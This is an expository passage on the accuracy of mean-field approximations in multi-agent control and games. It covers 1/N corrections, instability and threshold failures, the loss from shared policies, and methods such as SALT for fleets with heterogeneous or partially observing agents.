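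### Why smooth problems have errors of order 1/N

The basic bound adds the sizes of the errors, but fluctuations above and below the mean partly cancel in an expected reward. Suppose the reward is μ(1)², the square of zone 1's share. The infinite model predicts 0.37² = 0.1369 after one step. The expected square of a random number is its squared mean plus its variance, so the true expected reward for ten vehicles is 0.1369 + 0.0207, where 0.0207 is the variance of zone 1's share.

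The error is thus 0.0207 with 10 vehicles and 0.000207 with 1,000. Making the fleet 100 times larger divides the error by 100, but divides the fluctuations in zone 1's share by only 10.

The same happens with any smooth reward. Near the mean field, the reward is approximately a constant plus a term proportional to the deviation and another proportional to its square. If the deviation averages zero, the linear term disappears from the expected reward. The squared term remains, and its average is proportional to the variance, which is of order 1/N.

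If the dynamics are curved, meaning that Φ is not linear in μ, the deviation doesn't average exactly zero after the first step, and this adds a bias of its own. Gast, Latella and Massink (2018), in *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models*, compute both effects. They assume that Φ and the reward h have continuous second derivatives. If the population starts exactly at the mean field's starting distribution, then for large N

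E[h(μ_t)] ≈ h(m_t) + (1/N) [ Dh · V_t + ½ D²h · W_t ]

Here D and D² stand for first and second derivatives, evaluated at m_t. The matrix W_t is N times the covariance of the shares, and the vector V_t is N times the bias in their means, both up to terms that vanish as N grows. They start at zero and follow

W_{t+1} = Γ(m_t) + A_t W_t A_tᵀ

V_{t+1} = A_t V_t + ½ B_t · W_t

The matrix Γ is the covariance of the new multinomial draws, multiplied by N. A_t contains the first derivatives of Φ, which carry old errors forward, and B_t contains the second derivatives, which turn variance into bias. A program only has to run these equations once, and can then divide the result by N for any population size.

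For the three-zone fleet, Φ is linear, so B_t and V_t are zero. Zone 1's entry in W is 0.207 after one step and 0.2015 after two. Of that 0.2015, 0.1765 comes from the second step's random draws and 0.025 from the first step's. The entry eventually settles at 0.181.

With γ = 0.9, the discounted total of μ(1)² is about 0.97 in the infinite model. With N vehicles it is higher by 1.68/N, which is 0.17 for ten vehicles and 0.0017 for a thousand. L_R is 1 for this reward, so the basic bound is 7.7 for ten vehicles and 0.77 for a thousand, about 46 and 460 times the actual gaps.

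A gap of this size can still matter if the planner has to respect a limit. Suppose that μ(1)² measures congestion and the city requires its expected discounted total to stay below 1. The policy meets this constraint in the infinite model, but a fleet of ten would have a total of 1.14, and only fleets of more than about 60 vehicles would get below 1. A planner can avoid such violations by solving the infinite problem with a stricter limit, lowered by a bound on the value gap that holds for the constrained quantity as well as the reward. This bound is of order 1/√N if the constrained quantity is Lipschitz, and a smooth one may need a margin of only order 1/N. The stricter limit also excludes some policies that the fleet could have used, which can reduce the reward.

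Averages over many runs converge to the mean field at the rate 1/N. In a single run, the distribution differs from the mean field by an amount of order 1/√N, which is the relevant figure for a planner who worries about one bad day.

Gast and colleagues call the corrected formula the refined mean field approximation. It extends a 2017 result by Nicolas Gast and Benny Van Houdt on the long-run behaviour of continuous-time systems. The correction removes the error of order 1/N and, in sufficiently smooth models, leaves one of order 1/N². *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) proves this for populations whose members differ. *Bias and Refinement of Multiscale Mean Field Models* (2022) proves it for the steady state of systems in which a population changes slowly while its surroundings change fast.

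### Measured errors

Gast and colleagues tested the approximation on an epidemic among computers, each of which is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. A susceptible computer becomes exposed with probability 0.01 plus 0.08 times the share of computers that are infected, and recovered computers eventually lose their protection. The table gives the average share of computers in each state after 1,000 steps for a network of only ten computers, with the simulation averaged over 100,000 runs.

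| Shares with 10 computers | Susceptible | Exposed | Infected | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.231 | 0.462 |
| Infinite model | 0.164 | 0.119 | 0.239 | 0.478 |
| Infinite model with 1/N correction | 0.189 | 0.116 | 0.232 | 0.464 |

The infinite model's largest error here is 0.027, and the correction reduces it to 0.002. At earlier times the uncorrected error sometimes exceeded 0.05, while the corrected error always stayed below 0.01. With 50 or more computers, the curves were almost indistinguishable.

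The error can be much larger for a quantity that is a strongly nonlinear function of the shares. In a second experiment, ten wireless sensors sent data through five gateways. The researchers estimated a sensor's average waiting time by dividing the share of waiting sensors by the rate at which sensors became ready to send. This ratio rises sharply when few sensors are collecting data, since only those can become ready. The simulated average was almost 50% above the infinite model's prediction. With 1,000 sensors and 500 gateways, the two agreed closely.

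With 15 devices, correcting the shares and then taking their ratio removed little of the error. Most of the error came from averaging the ratio, which is a curved function of the shares, so the correction has to apply to the ratio itself.

To guarantee the 1/N rate at all times, Gast and colleagues require the infinite model to have a single resting point that attracts every path. Small deviations from that point must also shrink by at least a fixed factor per step. They show what happens without this last condition in a model with two states, 0 and 1. An agent in state 1 always moves to state 0, and an agent in state 0 moves to state 1 with probability α times the share of agents in state 0.

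With α = 0.6, a small deviation from the resting point changes sign at each step and shrinks by about 16%. The corrected approximation was very accurate at all times, even for ten agents. With α = 0.75, small deviations still change sign but barely shrink, so random errors persist much longer. The long-run error in the share of agents in state 0 was approximately −0.0975/√N + 0.14/N. For a thousand agents, this is about −0.003, roughly twenty times the size of the 1/N term alone. The corrected approximation also failed after about 7 steps with 10 agents and after about 12 steps with 30.

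The error doesn't always shrink gradually as the population grows. In another model, agents hold opinion A or B and repeatedly form teams of three, whose members all adopt the team's majority opinion. When 60% of 160 agents started with opinion A, the infinite model tracked the average of 1,000 simulations well. With 32 agents, it was considerably off, and the 1/N correction hardly helped. The infinite model always predicts that A wins, but in a small group chance sometimes gives B the majority, and the whole group then settles on B.

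## When the approximation fails: unstable dynamics, long horizons and thresholds

The recursion e(t+1) ≤ L e(t) + √(|X|/N) gives only a weak bound on the error at later steps when L is above 1. If each step doubles the distance between two distributions, an error of one in a thousand can grow to the size of the whole population in ten steps. The recursion is only an upper bound, so the true error might stay small, but Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, construct a game in which the error does grow this fast.

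### A game balanced on an even split

Each agent in the game is on the left or the right and repeatedly picks action A or B. There are six states: Left, Right, and four states that record an agent's side and its last action. At even steps every agent is at Left or Right, picks an action and moves to the matching recording state. At odd steps it collects a reward and moves back to Left or Right. The probability of moving to Left depends only on the share x of agents now on the left:

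- 0 if x is below 7/16
- 1/2 + 8(x − 1/2) if x is between 7/16 and 9/16
- 1 if x is above 9/16

If 51% of the agents are on the left, each agent has a 58% chance of going left next, regardless of its current side or action.

An infinite population that starts evenly split stays evenly split, because a share of exactly 1/2 gives a probability of exactly 1/2. With N agents, each starts on a random side, so x typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√N). Two steps later the expected imbalance is eight times as large, and the new draws add some randomness. The proof allows this randomness to cancel up to three eighths of the enlarged imbalance, so the imbalance still grows at least fivefold every two steps. Yardim and colleagues show that it grows at least this fast with a probability of at least 9%. Once x leaves the steep range, all the agents move to the same side and stay together from then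 on.

For a million agents, 1/√N is 1/1000. After m rounds of two steps the imbalance is of order 5ᵐ/1000, so it reaches the size of the population after log₅(1000) ≈ 4.3 rounds. A direct calculation with the normal approximation gives a similar answer. The probability that all million agents are on one side is about 81% by step 8 and about 98% by step 10. For a billion agents, the imbalance takes about 6.4 rounds to reach the size of the population, so making the population a thousand times larger keeps the infinite model accurate for only about four more steps.

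Averaging over many runs hides this. By symmetry, the expected share on the left is 1/2 at every step, as the infinite model predicts, yet after ten steps hardly any run has a share near 1/2. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) makes a related criticism of the usual error bounds, which cover expected costs and so allow rare but large deviations. It proves bounds that hold uniformly over the relevant states, under stronger smoothness conditions than the usual Lipschitz ones.

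### What the limit policy loses

The reward for action A is the share of agents on the agent's own side, divided by the share on the fuller side. The reward for action B is the share on the opposite side, divided by the same number. Small bonuses, which the calculations below ignore, make the equilibrium unique. When the agents are evenly split, both rewards equal 1, and in the infinite model's equilibrium each agent picks A or B with equal probability.

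After all the agents have gathered on one side, A pays 1 and B pays 0, so the equilibrium policy earns 1/2 on average. An agent that always picked A would earn 1. It would gain 1/2 every two steps, or about H/4 over a horizon of H steps, minus whatever it missed before the agents gathered. Yardim and colleagues prove that the exploitability is at least

H/4 − 24 − (5/9) log₅ N

For a million agents this is H/4 − 28.8, which is positive only if H is above about 115. The constants are conservative, since the agents have usually gathered by step 8.

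The theorem states, up to unspecified constants, that either N is at least of order 2ᴴ or the exploitability is at least proportional to H. For a horizon of 20 steps, 2ᴴ is about a million, and for 40 steps it is about a trillion. This is consistent with the convergence theorems: for any fixed H the error still vanishes as N grows, but the population needed grows exponentially with H. Yardim and colleagues add that if the transitions may have any Lipschitz constant L, a more complicated game requires a population of order (L − ε)ᴴ for every ε > 0.

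The result concerns one agent's gain from deviating, but a cooperative population would be no better off, because every agent's average reward falls from 1 to 1/2. The average would return to 1 if they all picked A, so a good simple policy exists for N agents. Yardim and colleagues note that some fixed rule has per-step exploitability of at most order (log N)/H, which becomes negligible over long horizons. This rule can't be inferred from the infinite model, because in that model the agents never gather.

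### The discounted version

For every N and every γ between 1/√2 and 1, Yardim and colleagues construct a discounted game, again with six states and two actions, in which the infinite model's only stationary equilibrium has an exploitability of at least order

N^(−log₂(1/γ))

The transition probability is less steep here, with a slope of 3, and the proof guarantees that the imbalance doubles every two steps. The imbalance therefore takes log₂ √N doublings, or log₂ N steps, to grow from 1/√N to the size of the population. A reward that many steps away has weight γ^(log₂ N) = N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

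| γ | Exponent log₂(1/γ) | N^(−log₂(1/γ)) for a million agents | Increase in N needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.415 | 0.003 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.12 | 96 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 0.82 | about 6 × 10²⁰ times |

At the ordinary rate of 1/√N, a million agents would give 0.001, and four times as many would halve it. The table covers only the part of the bound that depends on N, and the actual loss also depends on an unspecified constant. The game in the theorem also changes with N, since one of its bonuses shrinks exponentially with the population. Even so, the theorem shows that rates slower than 1/√N, like the one in Motte and Pham's upper bound, aren't always due to a weakness of the proof.

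These are worst cases, and several common conditions exclude them. If neither the transitions nor the policy depend on μ, as in the three-zone fleet, L is at most 1. More generally, Yardim and colleagues show that the error in the discounted problem is again of order 1/√N whenever the operator is non-expansive, meaning that L is at most 1 for every policy. A short effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) also helps, because errors have little time to grow. Gu and colleagues impose a strict limit on the horizon with the condition γ(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1. In the game with slope 8, L_P is 8, so even for policies that ignore μ, their theorem applies only if γ is below 1/17.

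### Failures that take exponentially long

The even split is unstable, which is why the infinite model fails after a time of order log N. If the population starts in a stable configuration, small deviations die out and the approximation lasts much longer. The approximation can still fail if there is another stable configuration, because a large random fluctuation eventually moves the population to it.

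*Metastability and Sharp Propagation-of-Chaos Thresholds for Mean-Field Interacting Diffusions on the Circle* (2026) calculates how long the mean-field approximation holds for N particles that move randomly on a circle and influence each other. If D is the depth of the energy valley that holds the population in place, the approximation holds up to times of about e^(DN) and fails after that. This cut-off is sharp if, for example, no two stable configurations have the same energy. With D = 0.01, the approximation would hold for about 22,000 units of time with a thousand particles and about 10⁴³ with ten thousand.

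Some problems have no such limit. In linear-quadratic problems, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026) proves error estimates that don't worsen as the horizon grows. Part of the proof compares the N-agent and infinite solutions using a quantity h that starts at zero and follows

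h′ = −λh + Kh² + K′/N

The first term shrinks the difference, the middle one can make a large difference grow further, and the last adds an error because the population is finite. If N is at least 4KK′/λ², the first term outweighs the other two before h gets large, and h stays of order 1/N over any horizon.

### Rewards and rules that jump

So far the rewards and transitions have all been continuous, though steep. A jump in either causes a different kind of failure, which can appear after a single step and doesn't go away as N grows.

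Suppose each vehicle in a fleet is in zone 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the city charges the owner a fee of 1 whenever more than half the fleet is in zone 1. In the infinite model, the share is exactly one half, so the owner never pays. With 1,000 vehicles, the owner pays 49% of the time, and this approaches 50% as the fleet grows. If the probability is 0.49 instead, the owner still pays about 25% of the time with 1,000 vehicles, but almost never with 100,000.

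Planning tends to place the limit exactly on the threshold. If vehicles earn more in zone 1, the best plan in the infinite model is to put exactly half of them there. A real fleet of 1,000 could aim for 47%, which would reduce the chance of a fee to about 3% but also lower its earnings somewhat.

Independent movement doesn't help here, although it rules out the instability in Yardim and colleagues' game. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) gives a proof for agents whose transitions don't depend on the population. The proof still bounds the error by how much the reward can change when μ changes slightly, so it requires the reward to be continuous in μ.

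When the agents' behaviour jumps, the direction of the jump matters. Suppose agents change state a few at a time, and the share in zone 1 rises at a rate of 0.1 when it is above one half and falls at the same rate when it is below. An ordinary differential equation can't describe what happens at exactly one half, so mathematicians use a differential inclusion, which allows a range of rates at the jump. *A birth-death model of ageing* (2018) gives the general construction, which allows every average of the values that the expected rate of change approaches near the point. Here that means any rate between −0.1 and 0.1. From one half, the share can then rise, fall, or stay there for any length of time before doing either. The infinite model therefore has many solutions, and in a finite population the direction the share takes depends on chance.

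If the signs are reversed, so that agents leave zone 1 when it is too full and enter when it is too empty, the share returns to one half from either side. The solution is then unique, and a large population stays near the threshold. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) proves that, for agents with two states and rates that jump at several thresholds, the finite population converges to the inclusion's unique solution unless it starts exactly on a repelling threshold.

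*From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) studies agents who choose between two options based on thresholds for how many others have chosen one of them. It finds that the fluctuations due to discreteness almost surely vanish as the population size N grows. One step of the proof shows that at most one threshold matters at a time once 1/N is smaller than the smallest gap between thresholds. If the two closest thresholds are 2 percentage points apart, this requires more than 50 agents.

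These results depend on few agents moving at once. If the whole fleet reacts to the same histogram in the same step, all the agents in an overfull zone leave together, and the attracting threshold causes large swings. The short-sighted rule in Yang's resource game failed in this way when all 100 agents chose at once.

Thresholds can also differ between agents. In *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026), some people adopt a behaviour at the start, and everyone else adopts it once the share of adopters exceeds their own threshold. In one case, the share of people with a threshold below ρ is 3ρ² − 2ρ³. The deterministic model then has a tipping point at an initial share of one ninth. If 10% adopt at the start, adoption stalls at about 17%, but if 12% do, everyone ends up adopting.

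In a finite population, the thresholds are a random sample, and near the tipping point the particular thresholds drawn determine the outcome. Among groups with the same share of initial adopters, adoption can stall at around a quarter of the group in some and reach everyone in others. The distribution of outcomes therefore has two peaks, and its average is not close to either.

### Which theorems need a smooth policy

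Gu and colleagues assume that every policy is Lipschitz in μ. In their proof, an error in μ affects the next distribution both directly and through the agents' choices, which gives the factor 1 + L_Π. A policy with a threshold has infinite L_Π, so the theorem doesn't apply. The refined approximation with its 1/N correction also excludes such policies, because it requires the population operator, which includes the policy, to be twice continuously differentiable.

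The 2010 theorem of Gast and colleagues doesn't require the policy to be continuous. It assumes that the reward and the expected change in the distribution μ are Lipschitz in μ for each fixed action. In the infinite system, the path of μ is known in advance, so the controller can schedule actions by time, and the schedule may switch abruptly. A finite system that follows this schedule takes the same action at the same time whatever its histogram, so a small deviation in the histogram can't trigger a different action. The optimal values therefore converge over a fixed horizon. Gast and colleagues warn that the optimal policies for N objects can still have thresholds and may not converge as N grows.

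The policies in Yardim and colleagues' theorems depend on an agent's state, and in the finite-horizon case also on the time, but not on the population distribution μ. They are therefore trivially continuous in μ. The rewards and transitions are also continuous in μ, so a smooth policy does not protect against unstable dynamics.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to let agents react to the actual histogram. In the left-right game, an agent that knows which side is fuller can pick A on the fuller side and B on the emptier side. It then gets a reward of 1 at every reward step, for any N. This is a threshold policy, but its jump at an even split is harmless because both actions give the same reward there.

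Actions in that game don't affect who goes left. Where actions do affect movement, feedback can also remove the instability. Suppose an imbalance d between two zones would double at each step without intervention, and the planner sends back vehicles equal to 1.5d. The next imbalance is then 0.5d on average, so L falls from 2 to 0.5. Sending back more than 3d would overshoot and make the swings grow again. The factor 1 + L_Π in Gu and colleagues' condition doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts every reaction to μ as magnifying errors.

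With feedback, agents must learn the current distribution at every step, so the policy is no longer fully decentralised, as Bayraktar and Kara point out. Without common noise, the agents could instead follow the path of μ computed from the infinite model, which is nearly optimal for large N according to *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (2024). In an unstable system, the real distribution soon moves far from that path. In the left-right game, for example, agents would still compute an even split long after they had all gathered on one side.

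A planner can also solve the exact histogram problem for the actual N instead of the infinite model. Bayraktar and colleagues also use this problem as a starting point. The exact solution accounts for every random imbalance, and thresholds cause no difficulty. It requires the same information as before, but more computation. With six states, there are about 97 million possible histograms for 100 agents and about 8 × 10¹² for 1,000 agents. The planner also has to solve the problem again whenever N changes.

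Smoothing replaces a threshold with a gradual response. For example, each vehicle might leave zone 1 with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 as the share goes from 45% to 55%, instead of leaving as soon as the zone is more than half full. For a fixed horizon, the approximation then becomes accurate as N grows. But the response still has a slope of 10, steeper than the slope of 8 that sends all the agents to one side in the left-right game. The approximation may therefore still fail, though after a time of order log N instead of immediately.

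A gentler slope is safer but makes the policy less responsive. At γ = 0.9, Gu and colleagues' condition requires L_Π to be below 0.11, even when transitions do not depend on μ. A vehicle's probability of leaving could then rise by at most 11 percentage points between an empty zone and a full one, so the policy would hardly react to crowding.

Learning algorithms often smooth policies by adding a reward for randomness, which is a form of regularisation. Yardim and colleagues note that many convergence guarantees for mean-field games need heavy regularisation, which permanently biases the computed equilibrium. For example, suppose one action is worth 0.1 more than another, and the agent picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1/τ)), where τ sets the amount of smoothing. With τ = 0.1, the agent picks the worse action 27% of the time and loses 0.027 per choice on average. A smaller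 τ reduces this loss but makes the policy more sensitive to small differences in value.

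## What a shared policy costs, and agents that are not alike

The errors discussed so far come from replacing N agents with infinitely many. Making every agent follow the same rule can cause a separate loss, which remains even if the planner solves the exact histogram problem for the actual N. The loss is easiest to see when the agents have to spread out.

### Ten agents and ten slots

In an example by Arabneydi and Mahajan, n agents start in slots drawn independently and uniformly from n slots. Each agent then picks a slot to move to, and the move always succeeds. The group incurs a cost K unless every slot ends up with exactly one agent. If the agents can follow different rules, agent i goes to slot i, and the group never incurs the cost.

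A shared deterministic rule sends all the agents in one slot to the same destination, even if the rule uses the histogram. It can therefore succeed only if all the agents start in different slots, which has probability n!/nⁿ, or 0.036% for ten agents. Because K can be any positive number, a shared rule can do arbitrarily worse than separate ones.

Random choices help because they let agents in the same slot do different things. With two agents, the best deterministic rule succeeds half the time. If the agents toss coins whenever they start in the same slot, they succeed 75% of the time. With ten agents who know the histogram, the best shared rule gives each group of agents in the same slot its own set of destinations, one per member, and each member picks one of them at random. Different groups can't collide, and a group of three spreads out correctly with probability 3!/3³ = 2/9. Over all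 starting positions, this rule succeeds 10.6% of the time, about 290 times as often as the deterministic one.

Arabneydi and Mahajan note that randomized strategies don't improve a team's performance when the agents may have different rules. A randomized joint plan is a mixture of deterministic joint plans, and the best of these is at least as good as the mixture. But the best plan may give different actions to two agents in the same state, which a shared deterministic rule can't do.

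Letting the agents move repeatedly also helps. An agent that is alone in its slot can stay there while the others keep choosing at random among the remaining slots. All of them eventually find a slot, so sharing a rule causes a delay rather than a permanent failure.

### When the loss disappears

Two features of the example keep the loss from shrinking as n grows. The cost jumps as soon as a single agent is out of place, and the number of slots grows with the number of agents. Making the cost gradual is not enough on its own. If the cost is the share of agents that would have to move to make the distribution even, and all the agents pick slots at random, then the cost equals the share of slots left empty, which is about 35% with ten agents and ten slots and about 37% with very many of each.

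With ten slots and 1,000 agents, however, only about 3.8% of the agents would have to move, and with 100,000 agents, 0.38%. Random choices by many agents produce nearly the same distribution as a planner who places each agent individually. If the reward is continuous in the distribution, the difference in reward also approaches zero as the number of agents grows.

Braun and colleagues, extending earlier work on identical agents, prove a general version of this without assuming a shared policy. Their benchmark is a planner who sees every agent's full history and can coordinate all the actions. Averaging such a planner's policy over all ways of relabelling the agents doesn't change the expected cost, because neither the costs nor the dynamics depend on the labels. The planner can therefore treat the agents as exchangeable without raising the expected cost.

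Exchangeable agents can still coordinate. The planner could shuffle ten slot numbers and hand one to each agent, which treats them all alike but guarantees success. De Finetti's theorem rules out this kind of coordination in an infinite population, because an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one distribution, which may itself be random. For example, if exactly half of N agents go left, the correlation between any two agents' choices is −1/(N − 1), which approaches zero as N grows.

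In the limit, agents that all use the same rule and choose independently given the mean field can therefore match the best coordinated policy. Braun and colleagues show that this rule is also nearly optimal for large finite populations. They assume that the sets of states and actions are compact, and that costs and dynamics are continuous in the states, actions and distributions. The slot example violates the spirit of these assumptions because its cost jumps and the problem itself changes with n.

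### Sharing a policy but not a target

For a fleet of moderate size, the planner can restore coordination by giving the agents different targets. The shared policy takes the target as an extra input, so two agents in the same place can act differently. In the slot example, each agent gets its own slot number, and the policy "go to your slot" always succeeds.

Pezzetti and colleagues build a learning method on this idea for vehicles that don't affect each other's movements. The fleet should end up close to a target distribution ν. The final cost measures the mismatch by the optimal transport cost, which is the lowest average cost of matching final positions to targets. If the cost of each match is a distance, this is the Wasserstein distance.

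Let j_t(x, z) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards for a single vehicle that is at x and has target z. Let J_t(μ, ν) be the lowest expected cost per vehicle for the whole fleet. Pezzetti and colleagues prove that

J_t(μ, ν) ≤ min over A of Σ A(x, z) j_t(x, z), summed over all x and z

Here A(x, z) is the share of the fleet that is at x and receives a target at z. These shares must add up to μ(x) for each position and to ν(z) for each target. The fleet can thus do at least as well as a dispatcher who matches vehicles to targets using single-vehicle costs and then has each vehicle drive as if it were alone. The theorem separates choosing each vehicle's target from choosing how the vehicle gets there.

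The formula is an inequality because the right-hand side averages over future noise before matching vehicles to targets, while the best fleet policy can change the matching in response to that noise. Suppose two vehicles stand at an icy junction, with one target on the left and one on the right. Each vehicle independently slides left or right with equal probability. Reaching a target on the same side has a cost of 0, and crossing over has a cost of 1. A vehicle with a fixed target ends up on the wrong side half the time, so the bound is 0.5 per vehicle. If a dispatcher assigns targets after the vehicles slide, the cost is 0 when they end up on different sides. When they end up on the same side, one has to cross, and the cost is 0.5 per vehicle. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the optimum is 0.25 per vehicle.

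Pezzetti and colleagues bound this gap by a sum over the remaining steps. Each term is the largest expected distance between two independent outcomes of the same action, times the Lipschitz constant of the next step's single-vehicle cost. For the icy junction, the bound is 0.5, twice the actual gap. Without noise, the gap is zero and the separation is exact. They also prove that if a dispatcher repeats the matching at every step, using exact single-vehicle costs, the expected cost never exceeds the original bound.

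The method, SALT, learns the target-conditioned policy and an estimate of j_t with any standard single-agent algorithm. For each training episode, it usually assigns targets by optimal transport, but sometimes assigns them at random so that the learner sees a wider range of positions and targets. The targets stay fixed during the episode, and all the vehicles' experience trains the same policy. After training, SALT can reassign the targets at every step. With N vehicles and N targets, each reassignment is a one-to-one matching problem that an exact algorithm can solve in O(N³) time.

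In a first test, seven agents had to reach seven targets on an 11 × 30 grid within 100 steps, while noise sometimes replaced their chosen moves. Pezzetti and colleagues compared four versions of SALT with six multi-agent learning methods, including mean-field Q-learning. SALT's average travel times were 23% to 61% lower. Its four versions used different single-agent algorithms but performed similarly, suggesting that the improvement came from the separation. However, the competing methods had to learn the matching, while SALT uses a solver for it.

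A second grid test varied the number of agents from 2 to 128, with the grid's area growing in proportion. SALT reached 99% of the targets even with 128 agents. MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent policy-gradient method, didn't reach 70% with eight agents, even after two billion interactions with the environment. Where both methods succeeded, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer interactions.

The largest test included traffic lights and random congestion on a map of southern Manhattan with 2,087 intersections and 4,255 one-way road segments. Pezzetti and colleagues trained SALT with 20 vehicles and tested it without retraining on fleets of 1 to 100. They compared it with a baseline that matched vehicles to deliveries once, using nominal shortest paths, and then had the vehicles follow those paths. They left out the multi-agent learning methods because these would have taken too much computation.

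SALT's median improvement in travel time over the baseline was 14.8% with one vehicle and 21.3% with 100. A single vehicle has no others to coordinate with, so its 14.8% comes entirely from better routing. Better routing probably accounts for much of the improvement in larger fleets too.

The separation doesn't cover vehicles that interact strongly on the way, for example by colliding, or rewards that can't be written as a matching cost. Pezzetti and colleagues show that if the vehicles affect each other weakly, the extra loss is at most proportional to the strength of these effects.

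### Acting without seeing the distribution

SALT's dispatcher has to know where every vehicle is, and a policy π(u|x, μ) requires every agent to know the current distribution. In *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022) point out that the environment can change faster than this information can be collected, for instance in communication between vehicles. They therefore study agents that choose actions using only their own states.

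Without common noise, each agent can use the infinite model's precomputed distribution m_t in place of the actual μ_t and draw its action from π(u|x, m_t). This requires knowing the starting distribution, the policy and the transition probabilities, but not the reward function.

In the infinite population, this local policy behaves exactly like the original one, because the computed distribution is the true one. In a population of N agents, both policies stay close to the infinite model, so they stay close to each other. Mondal and colleagues prove that the local policy's value is below the best N-agent value by at most

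C (√|X| + √|U|)/√N, provided that γ(1 + 2L_P + L_Π(1 + L_P)) < 1

L_P and L_Π again limit how strongly the transitions and the policy depend on the population, and the constant C depends on these limits, the reward and γ. If neither rewards nor transitions depend on the distribution of actions, the term √|U| disappears. Mondal and colleagues tried but failed to remove √|X| in the corresponding case, where the distribution of states doesn't matter.

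The "best N-agent value" here is the highest value that agents can achieve with a shared, smooth policy that takes the actual distribution as input. The theorem therefore measures how much value agents lose when their policy lacks that input, not how much they lose by sharing a policy.

The condition on γ also makes the result less surprising. Unless γ is small, it allows only policies that hardly react to the distribution, like the similar condition in Gu and colleagues' theorem. When reacting to the distribution matters, local policies can lose much more. In the left-right game, agents that see which side is fuller earn twice as much as agents that rely on the predicted even split.

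Common noise breaks this method if the agents can't observe it. A vehicle that sees each citywide storm can update its calculation, but one that sees only its own zone can't tell which of the possible distributions is correct.

### Agents with partial observations

Some agents can't fully observe their own states. A small robot, for example, may have a noisy estimate of its position and see only nearby robots. Cui, Hauck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior*, model this with an observation y that has probability P(y|x, μ). All agents share a memoryless policy π_t(u|y), though a designer can include memory in an agent's state.

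With finitely many agents this is a Dec-POMDP, which in general takes doubly exponential time to solve. Cui and colleagues simplify it in three steps:

1. They let the population become infinite, so that μ follows a deterministic path.
2. They let the policy depend on μ as well as y. This gives the agents no real advantage, because μ is already determined by the time step.
3. They let a central planner choose one rule from observations to action probabilities at each step. This is an MDP whose state is μ, like the one for fully observed agents.

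After solving this MDP, the planner follows the path of μ and records the rule for each step. The agents then need only the list of rules, their own observations and a clock. Cui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the resulting policy approaches the best shared policy of the same kind. For finite sets of states and actions, the error in the distribution is of order 1/√N.

The planner's choice of rule must be deterministic, although the agents' actions may be random. Suppose all the agents should gather at one of two places, A or B. A planner who tosses one coin can send them all to A or all to B. If the agents execute this plan separately, each tosses its own coin, and the group splits in half.

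The theory leaves out common noise, which a list of rules prepared in advance can't respond to. Cui and colleagues expect that the analysis could be extended to include it, for example if agents observe the mean field.

In the experiments, 200 simulated agents were trained to gather in one place, to synchronise oscillators, and to align their directions of movement. In the alignment task, each agent saw only the relative directions of nearby agents. Scores ranged from 0, where the agents' directions cancel out, to 1, where they all point the same way. The agents scored above 0.9 on every surface tested, including a torus, a Möbius strip and a Klein bottle, and close to 0.99 on the torus. Across the tasks, the method usually performed about as well as MAPPO and a version of PPO in which agents learn independently, so its main advantage over them is its theoretical guarantee.

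### Several classes of agent

Real populations often contain different kinds of agent. Mondal and colleagues give the example of ride-hailing services, whose vehicles differ in capacity, range and profit. With K classes, the planner keeps a separate histogram and chooses a separate rule for each class. The size of the approximation error then depends on how the classes affect each other.

Let class k have N_k agents, with N agents in total. In the first case, agents react to the share of the whole population that belongs to class k and is in state x. Mondal and colleagues show that the error is at most of order

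(√|X| + √|U|) × (1/N) Σₖ √N_k

In the second case, agents react to the distribution within each class, regardless of the class's size. The error is then at most of order

(√|X| + √|U|) × Σₖ 1/√N_k

With a single class, both formulas reduce to the earlier bound. The table gives the factors that multiply √|X| + √|U| for 1,000 agents.

| Classes | Reacting to shares of the whole population | Reacting to distributions within classes |
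|---|---|---|
| One class of 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Two classes of 500 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| Classes of 990 and 10 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| 100 classes of 10 | 0.32 | 32 |

A class of ten agents has large random fluctuations, however many other agents there are. Suppose ten tow trucks serve 990 taxis. If every agent reacts to shares of the whole population, the trucks' fluctuations hardly matter, because trucks make up only 1% of it. But if the taxis' delays depend on what fraction of the trucks is in each zone, the trucks' fluctuations dominate the error. Dividing the population into more classes doesn't solve this, because it makes the classes smaller.

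These bounds compare policies that give each class one rule. Braun and colleagues show that this restriction does not worsen the best achievable performance in an infinite population. They extend the argument based on de Finetti's theorem to any fixed number of agent types, which they call clusters. Given the mean fields of all the clusters, agents can act independently, using one rule per cluster, and still match the best centrally coordinated policy.

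Each agent then needs to know only its own history and the clusters' mean fields. The result requires that no type's share of the population shrink to zero as N grows, so it doesn't cover a fleet where the number of taxis keeps growing but the number of tow trucks stays at ten.

### Unequal influence

Agents of the same type may still affect each other unequally. A junction's traffic depends mostly on the neighbouring junctions, for example. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this with weights W(i, j), where W(i, j) is the influence of agent j on agent i. Agent i then reacts to its own weighted distribution:

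μⁱ(x) = Σ W(i, j), summed over all agents j in state x

The weights on each agent add up to 1, so μⁱ is a distribution. Mondal and colleagues also require each agent's total influence on all agents, including itself, to be 1, which makes the matrix of weights doubly stochastic. The reward must also be affine in the distributions, meaning that it is a sum of the state and action shares, each multiplied by a constant weight, plus a term f(x, u) for the agent's own state and action.

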